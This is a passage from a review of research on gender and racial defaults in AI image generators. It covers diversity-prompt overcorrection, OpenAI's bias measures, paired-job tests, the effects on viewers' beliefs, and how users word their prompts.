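The prompt for 576 of the pictures was "color portrait photograph of a" followed by "person", "warm person" or "competent person". One researcher labelled the perceived gender of everyone shown, and a second labelled a fifth of the pictures and agreed with the first on all of them. The table gives the share of women, with 64 pictures per cell.

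| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 48% | 88% | 84% |
| "warm person" | 45% | 81% | 88% |
| "competent person" | 28% | 0% | 42% |

Weinmann and colleagues predicted that "person" would produce more men than women, but found the opposite. They also predicted that "warm" would raise the share of women, but it made no clear difference. Their third prediction held, as "competent" greatly increased the share of men. Because they preregistered all three predictions, readers can see that two failed and that the successful one wasn't picked out afterwards.

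The failure of "warm" to increase the share of women is weak evidence against a stereotype. Two platforms already drew women more than 80% of the time, which left little room for an increase, and "warm" can also mean warmly dressed. Weinmann and colleagues acknowledge that the word "color" may also have raised the share of women.

They suggest that companies' measures against bias may have produced the surplus of women. That could explain Midjourney's surplus, but the largest came from Stable Diffusion XL, which anyone can run without a prompt rewriter. They made their DALL-E 3 pictures through Microsoft's Bing, whose software may differ from ChatGPT's, so those results describe DALL-E 3 as Microsoft offered it.

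The main results combine the two dates, so they depend less on a single week but don't show whether a platform changed between them. With 32 pictures per prompt on each date, the share of women would have to shift by about 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Detecting a 7-point shift would take about 400 pictures per prompt on each date.

The other 768 pictures came from prompts for "a man" or "a woman", and they show differences that a count would not reveal. Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. Men's heads tilted by 5.6 degrees and women's by 7.7. Earlier research links smaller faces and tilted heads with lower perceived dominance. However, Stable Diffusion XL showed no gap in face size, and Midjourney showed no clear gap in head tilt.

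The researchers had also planned to count smiles. But everyone in DALL-E 3's pictures smiled and almost nobody in Midjourney's did, so they measured the curve of the lips instead and found broader smiles on women. That result is more tentative because they chose the measure after seeing the pictures.

### Asking for diversity

Users, like products, can try adding words to a prompt to diversify the people pictured. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* compared plain prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", with versions that explicitly asked for diversity. The pilot study covered five models and five jobs: chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. It used ten pictures for each combination of model, job and wording, or about 500 in total.

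The table averages the published results over the five jobs. The last two columns show how far the share of women was from 50%, in percentage points.

| Model | Women, plain | Women, diversity wording | Distance from even, plain | Distance from even, diversity wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 | 30 |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 | 38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 | 30 |
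| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 | 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 | 48 |

The diversity wording raised the average share of women in every model, but only Stable Diffusion XL Turbo came clearly closer to an even split. Grok-2 Image went from no women to only women among both chief executives and software engineers. The pilot calls this overcorrection. It also happened with race. Imagen 4's chief executives were all white with the plain prompt, and none were white with the diversity wording.

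A likely reason is that diversity is a property of a set of pictures, but the model draws each picture separately. If every request asks for diversity and the model always responds by drawing someone who departs from the stereotype, the pictures will all be similar. A rewriter that picks a gender at random for each request avoids this problem.

The pilot used ten pictures per job, which is too few to rank the models, and it includes no significance tests. But chance can't plausibly explain a change from no women in ten pictures to women in all ten.

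A small trial suggests that overcorrection also occurred in a more recent version of ChatGPT. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) tested the system in April 2026 by requesting one picture for each of 11 jobs, using a new account with memory and personalisation off. Four of the 11 people were women. With an added instruction to avoid stereotypes, at least ten were women, and nine had the same short dark hair. (The article says that all 11 were women but describes one, a line cook, as a man.) One picture per prompt is too few to estimate how often a prompt produces women, but the similarity of the women fits the explanation that the system repeats one answer to a request for diversity.

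### Tests by the developers

Developers can test their products with far more pictures, and they know how the parts fit together. The most detailed example here is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o. OpenAI used "under-specified prompts" such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", so its basic method matches that of outside researchers. It reported three measures:

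- **Class distribution** is the share of people in each group, over all prompts.
- **Frequency of heterogeneous outputs** is the share of prompts that gave more than one group in 20 tries.
- **Shannon entropy** measures how evenly the people are spread over the groups. It is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is each group's share, scaled to run from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1 (an even spread).

The table gives the results for prompts about one person.

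| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave both men and women | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |
| Entropy for skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, but improved much more on race and skin tone than on gender. Its gender defaults were still rigid, with 54% of the prompts giving only one gender in all 20 tries (second row). The overall split of 79% to 21% does not show this. That split has an entropy of 0.74, but the reported value is 0.27, about the same as for a split of 95% to 5%. OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, with most prompts leaning heavily one way.

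The frequency of heterogeneous outputs is a lenient measure, because a prompt counts as heterogeneous if just one picture in 20 differs from the rest. A model that draws men 95% of the time for a prompt will include at least one woman in 20 pictures 64% of the time. As OpenAI notes, more tries would raise the figure without any change to the model. The 85% for race therefore means that most prompts produced at least one person outside the most common group, but the model could still strongly favor that group.

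OpenAI also tested for the Gemini problem with prompts that imply who should appear, such as "The founding fathers". The people matched the prompt 92% of the time for DALL-E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. The programmer Willison thought that this test seemed inspired by Gemini's early mistakes. It is a useful check on the other measures because a product could score well on variety by changing everyone's race at random.

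OpenAI set no target for any of these measures, so the product could improve on them, but no score counted as a failure. The addendum states that there is no single correct balance, and that OpenAI hoped eventually to adapt the people in its images to each user's location. If OpenAI did this, auditors would need to repeat their tests from several countries.

Two later cards, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, report how well the filters block sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited pictures, but not what kinds of people appear when a prompt doesn't specify. OpenAI may still run this test privately, but outsiders can't see whether the 2025 improvements lasted. The lack of racial variety that Balestri found in GPT Image 1.5 is a reason to question whether they did, though different prompts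 and labels could explain it.

### Two people in one picture

Product audits can miss bias because companies can tune a product to do well on familiar prompts. "A photo of a doctor" has been a standard test for years, and a prompt rewriter can easily detect it. The image model might still contain the associations that the audit was meant to find, and these might affect less familiar requests.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, tested prompts for pictures of two people. They took 20 jobs stereotyped as male and 20 stereotyped as female, and gave DALL-E 3 prompts such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right" for 800 ordered pairs of jobs. They also requested three single-person pictures for each job. Paid workers labelled the people in the pictures as masculine or feminine. A second experiment compared senior and junior roles in the same line of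 work.

Their stereotype score is the share of people who match the stereotype minus the share who don't. The table converts the scores to percentages.

| People counted | One person per picture | Two people per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Men in jobs stereotyped as male | 35% | 75% |
| Women in jobs stereotyped as female | 75% | 73% |
| Men in senior roles | 36% | 60% |
| Women in junior roles | 69% | 59% |

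When DALL-E 3 drew one person at a time, most of the people in stereotypically male jobs were women, so a standard audit would have found no male stereotype. When it drew two people together, three-quarters of the people in those jobs were men. The single-person sample for those jobs included only 60 pictures, but chance can't explain a 40-point rise in the share of men.

Part of the rise may come from a tendency to draw one man and one woman when asked for two people. In that case, even a slight association would decide who gets which job. For single pictures, the share of men was 35% in the male-stereotyped jobs and 25% in the female-stereotyped ones. If the model drew both people independently at those rates, and only the mixed pairs counted, the man would have the male-stereotyped job in

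(0.35 × 0.75) ÷ (0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 62%

of them. This rough calculation uses averages over all the jobs, but it suggests that mixed pairs explain much of the rise from 35% to 75%, though not all of it. Either way, the pairs revealed an association that the single pictures had hidden.

Wan and Chang also tried adding a sentence saying that anyone could hold either job "irrespective of their gender". For the most stereotyped jobs, this cut the share of people who matched the stereotype from 96% to 63%. For senior and junior roles, the share fell past 50%, from 59% to 44%. Having a language model inspect several pictures and write corrections worked better, bringing both shares close to 50%.

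These results partly support the objection. DALL-E 3's balance on single-person prompts didn't carry over to pairs, just as the debiased model that Plitsis and colleagues tested was balanced on a fixed template but not on other prompts. However, the results don't show that OpenAI tuned the product to pass audits. OpenAI had openly tuned it to vary people in vague requests, and its test prompts included requests from real users. A rewriter designed for prompts about one person could fail on prompts about two even if no one meant to mislead auditors.

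Wan and Chang's study is also out of date, because it covers only DALL-E 3 and ChatGPT has since moved to newer image models. They tried a Stable Diffusion model too, but it usually failed to draw both people, so they left it out. OpenAI's 2025 tests included groups, and 56% of the people GPT-4o drew in them were men. But OpenAI's example, "three construction workers", gives everyone the same job, so it can't show whether the model draws a chief executive as a man and an assistant as a woman. Auditors can repeat the paired test on current products and keep some prompts unpublished so that companies can't tune for them.

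### Which version of the product?

The best reply to the objection is that people use the whole product, not the image model alone. If a rewriter varies the doctors in the images, users see varied doctors, whatever the model would have drawn without it. For the same reason, Urman and colleagues argue for auditing systems as companies deploy them. A test of the image model alone would have missed the snow and the kangaroos. By this reasoning, Balestri's finding that GPT and Gemini have opposite gender defaults is informative even though nobody outside the companies can explain it.

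An audit that uses only familiar prompts misses the pairs, groups and historical scenes that users also ask for. Results for one product also may not hold for a business that reaches the same image model through an API with different software around it. OpenAI warned in 2023 that ChatGPT and the API could give different results for DALL-E 3 because their safeguards differed.

Four tests of DALL-E 3 show that a reader may learn little from a product's name. All four used prompts that asked for one person without specifying gender.

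| Test | Prompts | Women |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 addendum | Individuals, such as "a doctor" | 14% |
| Weinmann and colleagues, through Bing | "color portrait photograph of a person" | 48% |
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, through the API | Five jobs | 64% |
| Wan and Chang | 40 jobs | 70% |

The results for race differ even more. OpenAI classed 90% of the people in DALL-E 3's images as white, while the pilot's labellers classed an average of 84% as Asian. The prompts and racial categories differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Differences in how the prompts were rewritten could account for much of it, and saved copies of the rewritten prompts would have shown whether they did. Without such copies, a claim about "DALL-E 3" needs at least the date, the prompts and the researchers' method of access.

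## Studies of viewers and users

A bias score for a set of pictures matters to people only if it predicts how they respond to the pictures, such as whether they notice a skew, object to it, or form false beliefs because of it. *BAFIS* compared bias scores with people's own ratings of bias.

The researchers took 755 prompts about 151 jobs, in English and German, from the existing MAGBIG collection and added 302 prompts about groups of workers in the same jobs. They generated four pictures per prompt with each of five models, or 21,140 in all. Visitors to their website saw pictures from two models for the same prompt and chose the better model, or neither, on bias, image quality and match to the prompt. The site collected 459 of these comparisons in a month. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of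 the time. The table gives results for English prompts.

| Model | White faces | Rating for bias (higher is better) | Rating for image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 1050 | 804 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 1033 | 990 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70% | 1061 | 1075 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 954 | 1189 |
| Playground 2.5 | 91% | 902 | 942 |

The two models that drew the most white people got the worst ratings for bias. The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.7 in the expected direction, but with only five models, random rankings would agree at least this well 12% of the time. Midjourney's 11-point lead means that visitors would prefer it only 52% of the time, which about 25 comparisons per pair of models can't distinguish from a tie. The BAFIS researchers nevertheless treat its first place as a conflict with the statistics, which favour DALL-E 3.

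Visitors seem to have judged bias separately from quality, since FLUX.1-dev came first for quality and fourth for bias. Its low rating for bias is harder to explain, given that its gender balance was nearly even for plain English job titles. However, the split can be even across all jobs but very uneven within each job, and visitors saw one job at a time.

The gender score is uncertain because it rests on only four pictures per prompt. It measures the average distance from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. DALL-E 3 had the best result, at 0.195. If the score is calculated prompt by prompt, a model that draws men and women equally often, with one person per picture, would get about 0.19 by chance. Visitors faced the same problem, because four pictures from such a model will all show the same gender one time in eight.

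### Changing the language

Switching prompts from English to German raised the share of white faces in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 68% to 97%. The share also rose by 12 percentage points in Midjourney and 7 in FLUX.1-dev. It hardly changed in DALL-E 3, probably because its prompt rewriting translates German prompts into English.

The German results look more balanced by gender. Women made up 30% of the people in construction and maintenance jobs, compared with 14% in English, and 59% of those in healthcare and social services, compared with 72% in English. But German job titles usually have a grammatical gender. "Buchhalter" can mean a male accountant or any accountant, while "Buchhalterin" means a female accountant, and the German prompts included both forms. If the averages cover both forms, a model that followed the grammar would move towards an even split in every job, whatever gender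 it associated with the work.

### The mix that users want

Many bias scores treat an even split as the ideal, but users may not. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) tested this with 719 people in the United States. Participants first estimated the share of men or women in six groups, including chief executives, nurses and thieves. Unrelated questions hid the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one group, ranging from no women to ten, and chose the one with the most appropriate mix.

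The average choice differed from an even split in all six groups, always towards the mix participants believed was real. In three groups, the mix they chose did not differ significantly from the one they believed was real. A model could therefore score poorly against an even split and still give most users what they want.

Participants wanted pictures to match their beliefs about the world, and those beliefs may be wrong. They also judged groups of ten, where the mix is visible, but many users ask for a picture of one person. Richter and colleagues add that users' preferences don't determine what is ethically appropriate.

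### Noticing a skew

Weinmann and colleagues found that the prompt "a competent person" mostly produces men, but a user who enters it once and gets a man can't tell that. People's assumptions about AI may also affect whether they suspect a skew. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, a post from the German research institute bidt, reports preliminary findings that people see AI systems as fairer than human creators but think AI-generated content needs closer checking.

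In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that generated portraits of people in science and technology showed almost only white men, who also tended to be older. In a separate experiment, 495 people judged pictures of college students or older people that supposedly came from either AI or a human. Participants saw less bias in the pictures of students if they thought AI had made them. For pictures of older people, believing that AI had made them did not reduce perceived bias, and participants reported more moral outrage. The experiment compared students with older people, so it does not show how viewers react to a page of male engineers.

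*GLEaN* (2026) showed 291 people in the United States one of two summaries of Stable Diffusion XL's defaults. One group saw 40 composite portraits, each blended from more than 1,000 pictures for one prompt. The other saw a table with the gender split and average skin tone for each prompt. Both groups noticed the main patterns, such as darker skin in roles related to crime and lighter skin in white-collar jobs.

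The portrait group looked for 56 seconds on average and the table group for 83. The paper concludes that portraits communicate the same information in less time. The time saved is clear, but the evidence that people learned as much is weaker, because the table group rated its own understanding slightly higher (3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.57) and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the table. Composite portraits also lose information, because each pixel takes the middle value from all the pictures. A prompt that gives 65% men and one that gives 95% could both produce a man's face.

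After seeing the patterns, participants agreed less that AI treats all groups equally (from 3.39 to 2.64 out of 5) and trusted AI outputs less (from 3.64 to 3.13). No group saw neutral material, so some of the drop may come from taking a survey that was plainly about bias. Republicans were more concerned after seeing the portraits than after seeing the table, but this was one of two significant results in 114 tests for differences between subgroups, and chance alone would produce about one.

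### Effects on beliefs and choices

AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether generated faces change beliefs about the people they depict. In four preregistered experiments, participants in the United States looked at six faces, described each one, and then estimated a percentage. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. The table compares the estimates made with and without pictures.

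| Participants estimated | Skewed set | Estimate after skewed set | Varied set | Estimate after varied set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White share of chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six white people | No clear change | One person from each of six racial groups | Lower |
| Male share of accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Higher | Three men, three women | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Higher | Men with varied facial hair | Lower |
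| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with head coverings | Higher | Three with, three without | Lower |

It made no clear difference whether participants thought the pictures came from AI or from an artist.

The 2024 version of the paper gives significance levels but no effect sizes. In the gender experiment, the p-values for both sets of pictures were below 0.0001. If each group had about 135 people, p-values that low imply a shift of at least about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect. If people's estimates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, for example, the shift would be at least 7 points.

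This is good evidence that the pictures influenced participants' answers, but weaker evidence that they changed participants' beliefs. Participants had just described the gender or race of every face, so many could have guessed the study's purpose. Someone who did not know what share of tailors are men might also have copied the proportion on the screen. A lower estimate is also not always more accurate. Only one in six people in the varied set of journalists was white, far below the white share of the US population.

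The skewed sets also differed in how likely a user would be to get them. Men appeared in 91% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of accountants and 99% of its pictures of tailors, so a user could easily get six men in a row. But only 61% of its chefs were white, so a user would get six white chefs in a row about 5% of the time.

Participants gave their estimates right after seeing the pictures, as in the image search experiment by Kay and colleagues. Suppose pictures carry the same 7% weight as in that experiment, and two people start with the same estimate of the share of men in a job. If one then saw only men and the other saw an even mix, their new estimates would differ by 3.5 points. The difference might disappear by the next day, or grow as people see thousands more pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues expect the effect to grow as generated pictures spread. To test this, researchers would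 have to vary what people see over months, then measure their beliefs, or decisions such as whom they hire, well after the last picture.

A skew can spread without changing anyone's beliefs, because people choose from the pictures a generator offers. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. Participants were more likely to choose a stereotypical picture when more of the options were stereotypical. Chance explains some of this, since a person who picks at random from five pictures of men and one of a woman will pick a man five times in six. Knowing about the stereotypes did not stop participants from choosing pictures whose stereotypes seemed harmless, but it could lead them to avoid harmful ones.

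### The prompts that people write

How much a model's default matters in practice depends on how often users leave demographics open. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 14 million pictures made with Stable Diffusion, along with the prompts users wrote for them, in *DiffusionDB*. Asadchy and Schich (2024) analysed the collection's 1.8 million different prompts, which came from users of the chat platform Discord, in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*. The median prompt had 23 words, compared with five in an underspecified prompt such as "a photo of a nurse".

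Asadchy and Schich searched prompts for words such as "woman" and "guy". By their counts, about 17% of the pictures came from prompts that mentioned only one gender. The other 83% includes landscapes, prompts that mention both genders, and prompts that name a particular person, so it is not the share that left gender open. To find that share, researchers would need to read a random sample of prompts and judge whether each one calls for a person and whether it implies a gender, race or age.

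Of the prompts that mentioned one gender, 68% asked for women, so a model with a strong male default could still produce mostly pictures of women on a platform like this.

Long prompts also contain indirect clues to gender. Even without words such as "man" and "woman", a simple classifier could identify the gender a prompt described more than three-quarters of the time. Words like "beautiful" suggested a woman, and words like "bearded" a man. Each added detail can change who appears in the images, so counts from a five-word prompt may be a poor guide to those from a prompt with 20 more words. Even the tendency to show nurses as women may not always carry over to longer prompts. Kolli and colleagues found that nurses remained almost all women in unrelated settings, but Plitsis and colleagues found descriptions that made most nurses men in an older model.

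These prompts may not be typical of what people write today. Asadchy and Schich describe the users as early adopters who were probably young and tech-savvy. Someone who asks a chatbot for a picture may write much less, and the product may then add detail to the prompt.

### Working around a default

There is a good argument for testing short prompts even if they are uncommon, because they leave the most choices to the model. Someone who types "a cancer survivor" may not have thought about who should appear. *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?* (2025) argues that correcting a default with a more detailed prompt takes time and requires the user to notice the problem. The correction may also be incomplete. Adding "African American" could change the race of the people shown but still produce young, attractive, smiling women.

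*Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Groote and Riccio, 2026) describes a study of ten artists trying to correct defaults in Stable Diffusion 3. The artists chose subjects they expected the model to misrepresent or censor, described the picture they wanted, and then generated up to ten pictures while thinking aloud.

Some problems were easy to fix. When "kimono" produced anime-style pictures, one artist asked for a "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" instead and got a realistic one. Other defaults were harder to change. An artist who wanted a female AI researcher wrote "No white person" and "No glasses", but neither instruction worked. Another kept getting pictures of a gay man shirtless and muscular, even after adding "fully clothed", and succeeded only by setting the scene in the mountains in winter. A third avoided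 naming a religious figure for fear of getting a caricature.

Sometimes a correction seemed to introduce a new stereotype. One artist asked for a tired café owner and varied only her background. The blonde women often smiled and posed anyway, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and focused on their work. De Groote and Riccio call this a secondary bias.

With at most ten pictures per artist, some of these patterns could be due to chance. When the artist who wanted a picture of an AI researcher added "Japanese" to the prompt, the scene outside the office turned dark, which the artist linked to a stereotype about overwork. Two pictures are too few to tell whether the word caused the change, which could be tested by counting the night scenes in 100 pictures made with the word and 100 made without it.

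The artists also chose difficult subjects, so the study can't show how often defaults hinder users. It does show that defaults lead users to make extra attempts, which a count from open prompts doesn't measure. Researchers can estimate the number of extra attempts by naming the group in the prompt. If every attempt had the 54% chance of success that Dai and colleagues found when they asked Qwen-Image for the opposite of its strongest defaults, a user would need about two attempts on average instead of one. For a few scenes, such as the woman mover, users might get the picture only by rewording the prompt.
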